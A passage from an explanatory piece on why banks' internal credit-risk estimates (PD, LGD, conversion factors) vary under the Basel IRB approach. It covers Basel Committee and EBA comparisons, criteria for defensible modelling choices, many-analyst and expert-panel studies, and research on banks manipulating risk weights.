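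When the Committee applied this adjustment to each of the 32 banks, the ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10% for 22 of them. It fell by more than one point at only two banks, with a largest fall of 2.2 points. It therefore rose by more than one point at the other eight, with a largest rise of 1.8 points, so most of the outliers were more cautious than their peers. Moving every bank to the median would have lowered the capital requirement at those eight, which may be one reason the Committee warned that benchmarks should not reduce variation at the expense of a general decline in RWA.

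The size of the effect depends on assumptions that the Committee could not check. It didn't know how much each bank had lent to each borrower, so it gave all the borrowers equal weight. In 2016 it reported that weighting the deviations by how banks' lending was spread across PD bands shrank the extremes to between 1 and 1.5 points and left most banks within half a point. The original calculation also treated each bank as average outside the three classes. When the Committee instead assumed that a bank deviates by the same amount throughout its lending, the effect became substantially larger.

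The exercise also covered little of the lending that produced most of the variation in credit risk weights across banks. On average, the listed borrowers made up 44% of participating banks' exposure to governments and 32% of their exposure to other banks, but less than 10% of their exposure to companies. Yet corporate lending produced 42% of the variation and lending to governments only 10%. Retail lending, which the exercise did not cover, produced another 34%. A bank that rates the world's largest companies much as its peers do may still have unusual estimates for the local builders and wholesalers that make up most of its corporate lending.

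The median is not necessarily correct either. As a rough check on the level of the estimates, the Basel Committee compared them with the standardised approach's weights for the same borrowers. IRB weights on banks and companies were generally lower, with lower averages at all but two participants, while IRB weights on governments were higher at 20 participants. The standardised weights are themselves crude, so this comparison cannot show which level is right.

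The spread in estimates for common borrowers is good evidence that banks' modelling practices affect the results, but much weaker evidence of leniency. When the Committee's staff visited some of the outlying banks, they heard that several had estimated PDs or LGDs for large, highly rated companies from the records of medium-sized companies, because their large borrowers had hardly ever defaulted. Many had also used expert judgment to adjust their LGDs for missing data. Where banks relied on judgment, their estimates varied in both directions and were not generally lower.

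### Comparing estimates with the defaults and losses that followed

The common-borrower method does not work for households, because they do not borrow from many international banks at once, and mortgages differ between countries, as do the courts that enforce them. For its 2016 study of lending to households and small firms, the Basel Committee therefore asked 35 banks from 13 countries for their past estimates and the actual outcomes. It divided the outcomes by the estimates to get actual-to-estimated (A/E) ratios.

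For PD, the Committee counted borrowers, so 90 defaults among 10,000 borrowers with an average PD of 1.2% would give a ratio of 0.75. It calculated the ratio for each bank, type of lending and year, then averaged it first over years and then over banks.

The average PD ratios were close to 1. The Committee's summary gives a range of 0.87 to 0.97 depending on the type of lending, although its detailed results show 0.86 for mortgages. Individual banks' ratios varied far more, with some below 0.5 and others above 1.5. If actual defaults were a perfect measure of true risk, a bank at 0.5 would have estimated twice the true risk and a bank at 1.5 two thirds of it.

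Actual defaults are an imperfect measure mainly because of the business cycle. They should exceed a long-run PD in bad years and fall short in good ones. To see how much this mattered, the Committee treated a year as stressed if the default rate reached a level it expected about once in seven years. That level was 1.7% for mortgages and 3% for credit cards and similar lending. About a quarter of the banks had experienced stress by this definition, and 40% had in card lending.

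| Type of lending | PD ratio, all banks | PD ratio, banks with stress | PD ratio, other banks | LGD ratio, all banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 0.86 | 1.04 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Small firms, treated as companies | 0.97 | 1.48 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Small firms, treated as retail | 0.91 | 1.26 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Credit cards and similar | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Average PD ratios for banks without stress are about 0.8 in every type of lending, so the cycle clearly explains some of the spread. But the test exaggerates how much. The Committee set its thresholds from the default rates of all the banks together, so a bank that always lends to risky households can exceed them every year without a recession. The test also selects banks for high actual defaults, the numerator of the A/E ratio, so the selected banks will tend to have high ratios. The banks without stress still differed widely,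 with mortgage ratios ranging from 0.09 to 1.76 and half of them between 0.63 and 0.91.

Short histories made it hard to go further. The banks' PD records averaged between four and eight years, depending on the region, and few banks went back more than five or six. If a bank's default rate is 0.75% in eight years out of ten and 2% in the other two, its true long-run average is 1%. A bank with an accurate PD of 1% would then have an A/E ratio of 0.75 if its records covered five good years, and 1.25 if they covered both bad years and three good ones. If another bank with the same borrowers set its PD at 0.75%, a quarter too low, its ratio over five good years would be exactly 1. A supervisor who relied on those five years would think that the accurate bank was too cautious and the optimistic one was right.

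The LGD ratios are lower, around 0.5 to 0.6 outside card lending, but this is not evidence that banks were generous with capital. The rules require LGD estimates to reflect losses in a downturn, and most of the records came from ordinary years, so actual losses should be lower than the estimates. For mortgages the rules also set a minimum LGD of 10%, and in some countries actual losses were well below that.

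Slow recoveries push the ratio down further. In a pool of 100 defaulted loans of equal size, for example, 60 might end quickly, with the borrower catching up or selling the house, and the bank losing 5% on each. The other 40 might go through the courts for four years, with the bank losing 35% on each. The average loss is 17%, but for the first few years the bank's records contain only the 60 quick cases, so the loss appears to be 5%. If the bank's LGD is 20%, its ratio is 0.25 at first and 0.85 in the end. A couple of the banks that the Committee interviewed gave this as the reason for their very low ratios. A low ratio on recent defaults can therefore hide an LGD that is too low.

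Before calculating anything, the Committee removed duplicates, missing values, overlaps and years before 2007, which left 59% of the PD records and 45% of the LGD records. Many of the estimates also came from models that banks had since replaced. Some outlying banks had recalibrated their models with newer data, which moved their ratios closer to the average. An old ratio could therefore be a poor guide to the estimates a bank was using by then.

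As in 2013, the Committee translated the differences into capital ratios, this time by assuming that every bank's RWA had the same relation to its actual losses. Over half of the banks stayed within one percentage point of 10%, and the extremes were 2 to 3 points away. The Committee said this range was similar to the one in the common-borrower exercise. That is weak confirmation, because the two exercises covered different lending and the later one included the effects of the cycle. Many of the outliers were banks that had been through stress.

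Two attempts to control for true risk more directly had little success. The Committee had data on features that should make a loan risky, such as the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house, but across countries it found only weak links between these features and actual defaults or losses. It then used regressions to remove the effects of country and year, after which the A/E ratios of most of the banks no longer differed by a statistically significant amount.

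This result is hard to interpret as evidence in the banks' favour, because most of them lent only at home and there were few from each country. Controlling for country therefore removes true differences in risk, such as those due to courts and house prices, along with any leniency shared by a country's banks or their supervisor. With only a few years of data, a real difference between two banks can also easily fail to reach statistical significance. The Committee acknowledged that data limitations had kept the study from achieving some of its objectives.

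The method is still useful when records are long. A bank whose default rates exceed its PDs for ten years, through good times and bad, has a problem that the economic cycle cannot explain. The Committee said it would need a longer series like this to judge whether a bank had calibrated its estimates well.

### Ten years of defaults, and the trend since 2015

European supervisors now have ten years of default rates for many banks. In its 2026 report the EBA compared them with PDs at the end of 2024, and on average PDs were higher than ten-year default rates in every asset class. This is only mildly reassuring, because the ten years to 2024 leave out the global financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis, so a PD above that average may still be below the average default rate over a full cycle. Default rates on most retail lending have also been rising since 2022, and the EBA noted that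 in some cases PDs had risen by less, possibly because banks' estimates were becoming less cautious.

The comparison across banks was less favourable. The EBA sorted banks into four groups by default rate, and the groups' PDs overlapped heavily. In lending to small firms, the second and third groups were hard to tell apart. Even in credit cards, where PDs followed default rates best, many banks in the riskiest group had PDs similar to those in the group below. A large part of the spread in PDs therefore remains even with a longer history than most banks could supply in 2016.

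The EBA tested whether differences in collateral explain differences in LGD. A bank that lends 50 against a building worth 100 should lose less on a default than one that lends 90. The EBA divided each bank's lending by the value of its collateral to get an average loan-to-value ratio, then fitted a straight line relating this ratio to the bank's average LGD. In corporate lending, loan-to-value explained only 15% of the variance in LGD. Among banks whose total lending was less than 2.5 times their collateral, LGDs still ranged from 10% to 40%. The link was even less evident for loans secured on property, where one would expect it to be strongest.

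The other 85% should not be attributed to practice, because a single average does not account for the type of collateral or how long a court takes to release it. Highly leveraged loans may also have distorted the corporate result, since a company's other debts can limit what a lender recovers. The Basel Committee had the same difficulty in 2013, when it compared the LGDs of 35 banks with a rough measure of their actual losses. It found a weak relationship for retail lending and no clear one for corporate lending, and suspected that banks in different countries did not record losses in comparable ways.

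The EBA also tracked the spread of estimates from 2015 to 2025, in samples of 29 to 40 banks that reported throughout. PDs for companies, for banks and for retail loans secured on property have clearly moved closer together. For companies, the interval covering most banks narrowed from 3.5 to 2.5 percentage points, but the range containing the middle half stayed about the same. (The EBA describes the wider interval as holding 95% of banks, but it appears to run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which holds 90%.) The spread of LGDs shows no clear trend, or only a slight fall, even though LGDs were the main source of disagreement when banks assessed the same borrowers in 2013.

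## When a modelling choice is defensible

Once a supervisor has allowed for differences in true risk, she has to decide how much of the remaining gap comes from defensible choices, meaning those a competent analyst with no stake in the result could make. This is hard because the capital rules leave many questions open and the evidence often supports more than one answer. It helps to look at some real choices before stating a test.

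### Choices that banks make

A bank has to decide how many years of defaults to average when it estimates PD. In the Basel Committee's survey for its 2013 study, banks used more than five years of their own records for almost all loan portfolios, but more than ten for only a quarter. Banks also disagreed about what a full economic cycle is. For three quarters of the portfolios, they looked for a period of above-average defaults to identify one, mostly in combination with other signs such as official recession dates.

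A few recent years of data better reflect the borrowers a bank has now, and a longer period is more likely to include a recession, so there is a case for either. The Basel Committee reported in 2016 that when banks' records miss part of the economic cycle, some banks correct the estimate, for example with past experience from the same country, and others do not. Making no correction is much harder to defend if the missing part is the recession.

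Banks also differ over whether PDs should move with the economy. Some estimate them from a short, recent history, so their PDs rise in a recession and fall in a boom. Others keep them close to the average default rate across good and bad years. The table shows both methods for an invented portfolio with a default rate of 0.5% in year 1 and an average of 1.0% over six years.

| | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Average |
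|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual default rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| PD that follows the cycle (last year's rate) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| PD that averages over the cycle | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Whichever of the two is lower | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The PD of the bank that follows the cycle is half the other bank's in year 3 and two and a half times as high in year 5. Over the whole period, their average PDs are almost equal. Neither method is systematically low, although a supervisor who compared the banks in a single year could easily conclude that one was.

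For LGD, the rules require banks to estimate their losses in a downturn, but the Basel Committee deliberately left the definition of a downturn flexible. Most of the 12 banks it met in 2015 complained about the lack of guidance. Some banks used a high percentile of their past losses. Others marked down collateral values on the basis of economic analysis or expert judgment, or applied a higher discount rate to expected recoveries.

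A careful analyst could argue for a discount rate of 5% or 10% a year, and that choice alone can change the capital requirement. Suppose a borrower defaults owing 100 and the bank recovers 80 three years later. At 5%, the 80 was worth 69 on the day of the default, so the LGD is 31%. At 10%, it was worth 60, so the LGD is 40% and the capital requirement is 29% higher.

Banks must also decide how to treat unresolved defaults, since recovery can take four or five years. In the earlier example of 100 defaulted loans, a bank that counts only the 60 finished cases gets an LGD of 5%. If it assumes that the 40 still in the courts will lose 35%, as earlier court cases did, it gets 17%. If it writes them off entirely, it gets 43%. If the slow cases do go on to lose 35%, counting only finished cases is the only one of the three methods that gives too low an LGD, even though it may look the most factual.

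The shortage of defaults among large companies affects estimates for credit lines too. In 2016 the Basel Committee found that banks commonly used data from medium-sized companies to estimate how much of an unused credit line a large company will draw before it defaults. They used the same data for governments and other banks. It is not clear how much error this causes. The Committee thought smaller companies might be better proxies than they looked, once banks had fixed other problems in their estimates.

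One of those problems concerns borrowers already in trouble. A bank that is worried about a company will watch it closely and cut its credit limit, so the company can't draw much before it fails. If the bank then applies this experience to its healthy customers, which it watches less closely, it will probably underestimate how much they would draw before failing.

The credit conversion factor is the share of an unused credit line that a bank expects a borrower to draw before default. Estimates of it matter because unused credit that banks had promised to customers made up almost 30% of lending under the IRB approach in the survey. A company that has drawn 40 of its limit of 100 has 60 unused. With a factor of 55%, roughly the average for companies among banks that used a figure between zero and 100%, the bank expects the company to owe 73 at default. With a factor of zero, it expects the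 company to owe 40, and the capital requirement is 45% lower.

Over a third of the banks permitted to estimate this factor set it at zero for large parts of their unused credit lines, because they could cancel those lines at any time without conditions. The Basel Committee found no empirical basis for the zero. A bank can use its right to cancel only if it notices that the customer is in trouble before the customer draws the money. Among banks that estimated separate factors for cancellable lines and other lines, the two were usually similar and well above zero.

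In 2013 the Basel Committee said that not all practice-based differences are undesirable, which fits the choices about windows, cycles and downturns. It also saw some benefit in diversity, since banks that all manage risk the same way may all move in the same direction and destabilise the system. But it's hard to see how this would excuse the zero factors, which the Committee said seemed contrary to the IRB rules. Those rules require estimates to rest on historical experience and not purely on judgment.

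### Four candidate criteria

Four criteria plausibly separate defensible modelling choices from others: the rules permit the choice, data support it, the bank adopted it before knowing its effect, and the bank applies it equally when it raises the estimate. Each criterion rules out some bad choices, but none is enough alone.

Whether the rules permit a choice is the easiest thing to check, but it doesn't settle the case of cancellable credit lines. At the time, the standardised approach and the foundation version of IRB both allowed a factor of zero for such lines, and banks using their own estimates held a wide range of views about what they were permitted to do. A bank could have had a respectable legal argument for zero without knowing how much its customers would draw. The rules also permitted nearly any averaging window, because they did not define a long-run average precisely. Supervisors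 can also refuse permission for a choice that good evidence supports. The banks in the survey that used a factor of 100% were all in one country, where supervisors were reluctant to consider anything lower. A bank there with solid evidence for 55% would not have had permission to use it.

Asking for data would have ruled out the zero factors immediately. It doesn't help in choosing an averaging window, because a five-year and a fifteen-year average are both correct summaries of real defaults. Real data can also mislead, as with the 60 finished cases that show a loss of 5%. The Basel Committee proposed in 2016 that the data behind a conversion factor should reflect the customers, products and bank practices to which the bank applies it. The requirement would stop a bank from treating healthy customers like closely watched ones, but it is too strict for a low-default portfolio, where such data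 hardly exist and a bank has to use a proxy or its judgment.

A bank that adopts a method before knowing its effect on capital can't try fifteen methods and keep the one that requires the least. Scientists often publish their analysis plans in advance for a similar reason. This safeguard is hard for a supervisor to rely on, because a banker can often predict the direction of an effect without calculating anything. Leaving out a recession lowers PD, for example, and a zero factor can't increase the expected debt. Good corrections also tend to come late. A bank whose defaults have exceeded its PDs for many years should change its method, even though it will know exactly what the change will do to its capital.

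Requiring a bank to apply its choices equally rules out the approach in the last row of the table above. That bank's PD follows the cycle in good years and averages over the cycle in bad ones. Each method is respectable, but switching between them gives an average PD of 0.7% when the actual default rate is 1.1%. The requirement doesn't help with the zero factors, though, because a bank can apply zero to every cancellable line. Since zero is always at the bottom of the plausible range, it never raises the estimate.

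Even-handed rules can also change an estimate substantially. Suppose two companies each have a credit limit of 100 and have drawn 98, leaving 2 unused. One fails owing 101 and the other fails owing 95. The first drew 150% of its unused credit and the second drew minus 150%, so the average is zero. Banks often cap such values at 100%, set a floor of zero, or remove them.

| Treatment of the two values | Average factor |
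|---|---|
| No cap or floor | 0% |
| Cap only | −25% |
| Floor only | 75% |
| Cap and floor | 50% |

Using both a cap and a floor is even-handed, and so is using neither, but the two banks' estimates differ by 50 percentage points. The rules also require some uneven treatment, since downturn LGDs and margins of conservatism are meant to raise estimates.

The four criteria are more useful together than separately. A fifteen-year window would pass all four if the bank adopted it for every portfolio before calculating the results and kept it through good years and bad. A zero factor fails the data criterion, and switching between methods fails the equal-treatment criterion.

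A bank can make only defensible choices and still reach an indefensible total. Suppose an estimate depends on five choices, each with two equally good options, one of which gives an estimate 15% lower than the other. A bank that always takes the lower option ends up 56% below a bank that always takes the higher one. An analyst with no stake in the result, picking at random, would take the lower option all five times in about one of 32 attempts. Checking the choices one at a time would reveal nothing wrong. To judge the total, the supervisor needs to know how widely the estimates of analysts with no stake would vary.

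### How far analysts with no stake differ

Researchers have measured this spread by giving many teams the same data and the same question. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams reported odds ratios, for which 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not.

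Much of the teams' freedom was in choosing which other factors to adjust for, and the 29 analyses used 21 different combinations. The teams' prior beliefs about the answer, their expertise and their ratings of each other's methods did not readily explain the differences in their results. This gives a supervisor little reason to expect that an analyst's credentials will help identify an unreasonable estimate.

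A larger experiment in finance compared this kind of disagreement with random error. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) gave 164 teams the same 720 million trade records for a European share index future and asked each to test six hypotheses about how the market had changed between 2002 and 2018. One was whether market efficiency, meaning how unpredictably prices move, had risen or fallen. Each team had to choose its own measure and report the average yearly change.

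The median estimate was that efficiency fell by 1.1% a year, and the middle half of the estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points. The teams' own standard errors, which measure uncertainty from limited data, implied a range of about 3.4 points. So for this question, the choice of method produced roughly twice as much spread as sampling error would have. The teams had little reason to look for a particular answer, because everyone who completed the project was guaranteed co-authorship of the final paper.

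Some of the spread came from choices that reasonable people could dispute. Teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find that efficiency had fallen, while some that compared days and months found that it had risen. But some of the spread came from averaging percentage changes. A measure that rises from 100 to 110 and then falls back to 100 has gained 10% and lost 9.1%, so its average change is a gain of about 0.45%, even though it ended where it started. Teams that averaged daily changes like this to get a yearly trend could make large errors, and one team reported a rise in efficiency of 74,491% a year.

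Better work was associated with less disagreement here, unlike in the red-card study. Menkveld and colleagues found that the spread was 25% smaller for each standard deviation improvement in how well outsiders could reproduce a team's results from its code, and 33% smaller for each standard deviation improvement in its peer-review rating. The teams' seniority, publications and experience made very little difference.

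Feedback and revision also reduced the spread in the teams' answers, by 47% over all the stages. After their first attempt, the teams received comments from two reviewers, then saw the five best-rated papers, and finally could revise their answers without writing code for the new ones. Some of the reduction probably came from correcting mistakes, but teams could also have copied the best-rated papers, and nobody knows the right answer to check against.

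These results are probably a better guide to LGD than to PD. The teams disagreed less on questions that left fewer decisions to the analyst, such as the share of trading done on behalf of clients, which they could calculate almost directly from the records. Estimating PD from plentiful retail defaults is closer to those questions. Estimating a downturn LGD from unfinished recoveries leaves many more decisions to the analyst, as measuring market efficiency does.

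The finance experiment also shows why a supervisor shouldn't insist that banks settle every method in advance. Menkveld and colleagues filed a plan before they started but departed from it after seeing the results, partly because they had not expected outliers as extreme as 74,491%. They switched to measures of spread that extreme values cannot dominate. The change is defensible because they explained it, left the original version available and published a comparison of the two.

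Few supervisors can recruit 164 teams. For researchers who can't, Silberzahn and colleagues recommended that a single analyst run every defensible version of an analysis and look at all the results. Their advice appears in the Association for Psychological Science article *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*.

A supervisor could do the same for Bank C, the invented lender that averaged fifteen years of defaults without the worst year and reported a PD of 0.5%. If windows of five, ten and fifteen years give 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.6%, Bank C's figure is below every estimate that uses all the years in its window, and the bank needs a specific reason for leaving one out. But this conclusion depends on which versions the supervisor counts as defensible. If leaving out unusual years were one of them, Bank C would be inside the range.

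### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an exercise closer to the estimation of rare disasters than red cards or share index futures are. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from six European countries analysed the risk of the same ammonia storage site. They came from consultancies, research institutes, a university and Britain's safety regulator, and none of them ran the plant. All seven had the same documents and could join one site visit, and the organisers shared the answers to each team's questions with all the teams.

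Six of the teams estimated how often each accident would happen. (The seventh only counted how many independent failures it would take.) For some accidents the estimates were close, and for others they were almost absurdly far apart:

| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch refrigerated pipe | once in 1.25 million years | once in 220,000 years | 6 |
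| Rupture of a pressurised storage tank | once in 2.5 million years | once in 77,000 years | 33 |
| Rupture or disconnection of the arm that unloads trucks | once in 6.7 million years | once in 480 years | 14,000 |

The teams also disagreed about the consequences. Their estimates of how far a lethal concentration of gas would travel after a pressurised tank burst in unfavourable weather ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. A planner's decision about where to allow houses would depend heavily on which team she had hired.

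Lauridsen and colleagues traced many of these differences to ordinary decisions. The teams took failure rates from different databases, or different figures from the same database, and considered different causes of failure. For one pipeline, they assumed lengths of between 10 metres and 1,000 metres. At a rate of one failure a year per 10 million metres of pipe, the shortest length gives an estimate of one failure in a million years and the longest gives one in 10,000 years. For another pipe, one team allowed for its use of only 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in constant use, which multiplies the estimated frequency by 438.

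Some of these are defensible choices, since two databases can be equally good. But a team that overlooks how rarely a pipe is in use has made a mistake, or at least an extreme simplification. The spread among disinterested analysts therefore includes some estimates that are not defensible. Having no stake in the result removes one motive for a low estimate but doesn't prevent errors. If a supervisor accepted any estimate within that spread, a bank's overly optimistic estimate could pass because other analysts had made mistakes.

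The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were more likely than others. The six that estimated frequencies were almost unanimous about the most likely accidents and fully agreed about the least likely ones. When banks rated the same borrowers in 2013, they also agreed on the ranking but not on the levels.

Analysts also seem to be poor judges of how much they disagree. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which teams gave error ranges for their estimates that were much narrower than the spread between teams. In the finance experiment, too, most teams underestimated the spread, even though the organisers paid them for accurate guesses. A bank's claim that its estimate is precise is therefore weak evidence that no other defensible estimate exists.

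CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists an earlier comparison of this kind on another ammonia store, whose aims included finding the origin and size of the uncertainties. Retail lenders can check their PDs against thousands of defaults, but nobody can watch an unloading arm long enough to tell whether it breaks once in 480 years or once in 6.7 million. The industrial cases are therefore most relevant to low-default portfolios, where defaults are also too rare to check the estimates against.

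### Asking a panel for the whole range

Nuclear engineers have a formal procedure for handling this kind of disagreement. In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power industry funds, each ran a large study estimating how often strong earthquakes would shake nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their results were very different for many of the same sites. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. In its 1997 report, the committee attributed much of the problem to how studies collected and combined experts' opinions, more than to the science itself.

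SSHAC wanted a study to represent the whole spread of views that informed specialists would hold after looking at the evidence, and did not ask experts to agree on a single best model. In 2012 guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described the goal as capturing "the center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The centre is roughly where the best estimate lies, the body is the bulk of plausible values around it, and the range includes the unlikely values that a competent specialist could still defend.

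SSHAC studies come in four levels, of which the third and fourth are the most elaborate. In a level 3 study, a small team of evaluators reviews the available data and models. The first workshop covers the important questions and the data. At the next, specialists who favour competing models present them and answer criticism. The team's job at this stage is to assess every theory impartially, including any of their own. The team then builds a preliminary model and presents it for comment at another workshop. A separate panel of reviewers follows the work from the beginning and checks both the science and the procedure. In a level 4 study, several evaluators each produce their own assessment, and a facilitator combines them.

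The evaluators usually express the result as a logic tree. The tree branches wherever specialists disagree, and the evaluators weight each branch by their confidence in it. In a simple case, severe shaking happens once in 10,000 years under one model and once in 2,500 years under another. If the evaluators give the models weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the average annual frequency is 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0004 = 0.00019, or about once in 5,300 years. A real tree has far more paths, and the study reports the distribution of results as well as the average.

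This would deal with two of the problems that arise with banks. Nobody can pick the lowest option at every branch, because the tree keeps them all. The evaluators also have to write down why they left a model out or gave it little weight, so a reviewer can challenge their reasons.

The weak point is deciding which interpretations count as technically defensible. A panel can exclude a view because it is unfashionable or because nobody invited its supporters, and it can include a poor one because a respected colleague holds it. These decisions can determine the result. In the Livermore study, one of the five ground motion experts expected much stronger shaking than the others, and his model had a very large effect on the average hazard. Strong earthquakes are too rare in the region for the records to show whether he was wrong, so the decision to include his model was largely a matter of judgment.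 Requiring panels to document such decisions makes them easier to challenge, but the reviewers usually come from the same field and may share its conventions.

The zero factors for cancellable credit lines show how an expert panel could go wrong. Suppose supervisors had convened a panel of experienced modellers in 2014 to decide which treatments were defensible. Over a third of the banks with permission to estimate the factor used zero for large parts of their unused lines, so their modellers would probably have defended it. The panel would have accepted zero if it had based its range on common practice, but it would have had good reason to reject zero if it had asked each proponent for evidence of how much customers actually drew.

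## When a low estimate is unwarranted leniency

The banks that assumed customers would draw nothing from cancellable credit lines had no data to support this. Some of their modellers may have believed that the right to cancel protected the bank, while others may have cared mainly about the capital the assumption saved. Researchers cannot observe these motives, but they can check whether low estimates are more common where they benefit the bank more.

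### Gaming, honest bias and selection

Gaming is deliberate leniency for a bank's own advantage. A bank is gaming if its staff know that the recession years belong in the default average and drop them to free up capital.

Honest bias is leniency without that intention. A manager may leave out the same recession because he is convinced, without evidence, that nothing like it will happen again. His PD is as low as the gaming bank's, and his bank is equally short of capital.

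Selection means building several models and keeping the one with the lowest result. It can produce a low estimate even if every model is sound. Suppose the true PD is 1%, and each model's result is right on average but typically misses by 0.2 percentage points in either direction. A bank that builds one model will report 1% on average. If it builds several and keeps the lowest, its average estimate falls:

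| Independent models built | Average of the lowest result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.89% |
| 5 | 0.77% |
| 10 | 0.69% |

With five models, the bank is required to hold roughly a tenth less capital than it should. The effect is smaller if the models share data and therefore errors. If half the variance of their errors is common to all five, the lowest estimate averages about 0.84%. A supervisor who examines only the submitted model will find nothing wrong with it, because the bias comes from choosing it over four others that she never sees.

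A bank that picks the lowest result to improve its capital ratio is gaming, but selection can also happen by accident. If staff recheck every model with a surprisingly high PD but accept those with low PDs, they will correct the errors that raise the estimate and leave in the errors that lower it.

### Judging by result or by intent

European law defines unwarranted leniency by its result, since Article 78 requires a supervisor to act on a clear underestimate whatever the bank's motive.

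The two definitions give different results for a bank that is wrong in good faith. Suppose Bank F lends to 10,000 small shops. Using a method it chose before calculating anything, it averages default rates over fifteen years, including a recession, and gets a PD of 1.0%. Shoppers then move online, and 1.5% of the shops default in each of the next five years, or about 750 in total, when the bank expected 500. By result, Bank F has underestimated its risk, and the supervisor should make it raise its PD. By intent, it has done nothing wrong. Its original estimate was not unwarranted leniency either, because a competent analyst with no stake could have made the same choice. But if Bank F insists on 1.0% after those five years, that estimate will be hard to defend.

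Bank G builds five models and, to save capital, reports the lowest estimated default rate, 0.77%. Its borrowers then do unexpectedly well, and 0.77% of them default. Comparing the estimate with the result would show no underestimate, but examining why the bank chose that model would reveal the problem. The bank will probably pick the lowest model again next time, when it may be less lucky.

For setting capital, the result of a low estimate is a better criterion than the intent behind it. Depositors are equally exposed whether a shortfall comes from greed or from a sincere mistake. Intent is also harder for a supervisor to establish than defaults, because a committee can usually give a technical reason for whatever it wanted to do. Intent matters more when the supervisor is deciding whether to punish the bank or how far to trust its next model.

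Testing a model against results is a weak deterrent on its own, though. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, pointed out that the capital rules specified no penalty for a model that performs badly. If a bank with such a model only has to start holding the capital it should have held all along, it saves money until someone notices.

### Looking for leniency where it pays

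Economists who study leniency mostly compare banks that gain a lot from a low estimate with banks that gain little, rather than judging individual models. If the first group reports PDs 20% lower on average, and true risk, method and random error are the same on average in both groups, leniency must account for the difference.

The usual measure of a bank's incentive to underestimate risk is how little capital it has. A bank near its regulatory minimum gains the most from a lower PD, because it would otherwise have to raise capital or lend less. *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) also relies on Jürg Blum's theoretical argument that the shareholders of a thinly capitalised bank have little of their own money to lose if it fails, and that the supervisor can take little from them if she later discovers misreporting.

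Like any comparison of incentives, the method misses leniency that all banks share, and it fails if banks short of capital have other reasons for low estimates, such as safer loans. Most disagreement about these studies is about how well they rule out such reasons.

### Risk weights before and after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche studied 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which received permission to use the IRB approach between 2007 and 2010. The researchers compared each bank's ratio of RWA to total assets before and after approval, allowing for the bank's size, total lending, economic growth and anything that affected all banks in a given year.

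After approval, the ratio fell by about 2.9 percentage points from an average of 51.5%. For the average bank, that would raise the capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital. The fall was concentrated among weakly capitalised banks.

The fall doesn't prove leniency, since the IRB approach was partly meant to let some banks hold less capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche therefore set out four explanations and derived a prediction from each.

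| Explanation | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Banks moved into safer assets | The fall disappears after allowing for types of loan | It disappeared in one version and persisted among weakly capitalised banks |
| Internal models measure risk better | Banks can reduce capital without becoming more fragile | Weakly capitalised banks reduced capital, but reported risk gave little warning of failures |
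| Internal models are faulty | Banks make more bad loans after approval | Bad loans rose only at well-capitalised banks |
| Banks manipulate risk weights | The fall is larger at weak banks and smaller under close scrutiny | Both predictions held |

The test for safer assets is the least convincing. Few banks reported their lending by type, so the sample shrank to 148 observations, each covering one bank in one year, and the overall effect of approval was no longer statistically significant. It became significant again when the researchers stopped controlling for the year, but the approval variable may then have picked up other changes over the same period. They put more weight on the weakly capitalised banks, where the fall remained after they allowed for loan types. In some tests, though, they counted a bank as weak if its ratio of Tier 1 capital (the most loss-absorbing kind) to total assets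 was below the sample average plus one standard deviation, which includes most banks. The pattern also held when they drew the line at the average.

The study tested whether banks were measuring risk better by looking at banks that failed between 2007 and 2010, including those that governments rescued, nationalised or forced to merge as well as those that went bankrupt. Among failing banks that had not yet adopted the IRB approach, reported risk rose before the failure, as it should. Among those that had adopted it, reported risk did not rise, and at the weakly capitalised ones it fell. It's hard to see how better measurement would make a bank look safer as it approached failure. But a failing bank may be selling risky assets in a hurry, which would legitimately lower its reported risk.

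The case against faulty models as the explanation depends on impaired loans, which are loans a bank no longer expects to recover in full. These rose after approval at well-capitalised banks but not at weakly capitalised ones, so the weak banks seemed to be choosing borrowers at least as well as the others. Mariathasan and Merrouche acknowledged that weak banks might instead be slower to admit that a loan has gone bad. They noted that weak banks also increased dividends relative to their assets after approval, as one would expect from less prudent banks.

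The fall in risk weights was smaller in countries with strong external auditing and larger where the supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee. Mariathasan and Merrouche argued that scrutiny should affect manipulation but not honest errors, since a supervisor is unlikely to know more about a bank's risks than the bank does. But close scrutiny can also reduce honest bias, because a supervisor sees many banks' models and can tell when one has left out a financial crisis, as supervisors did with two of the banks that the Basel Committee visited in 2013.

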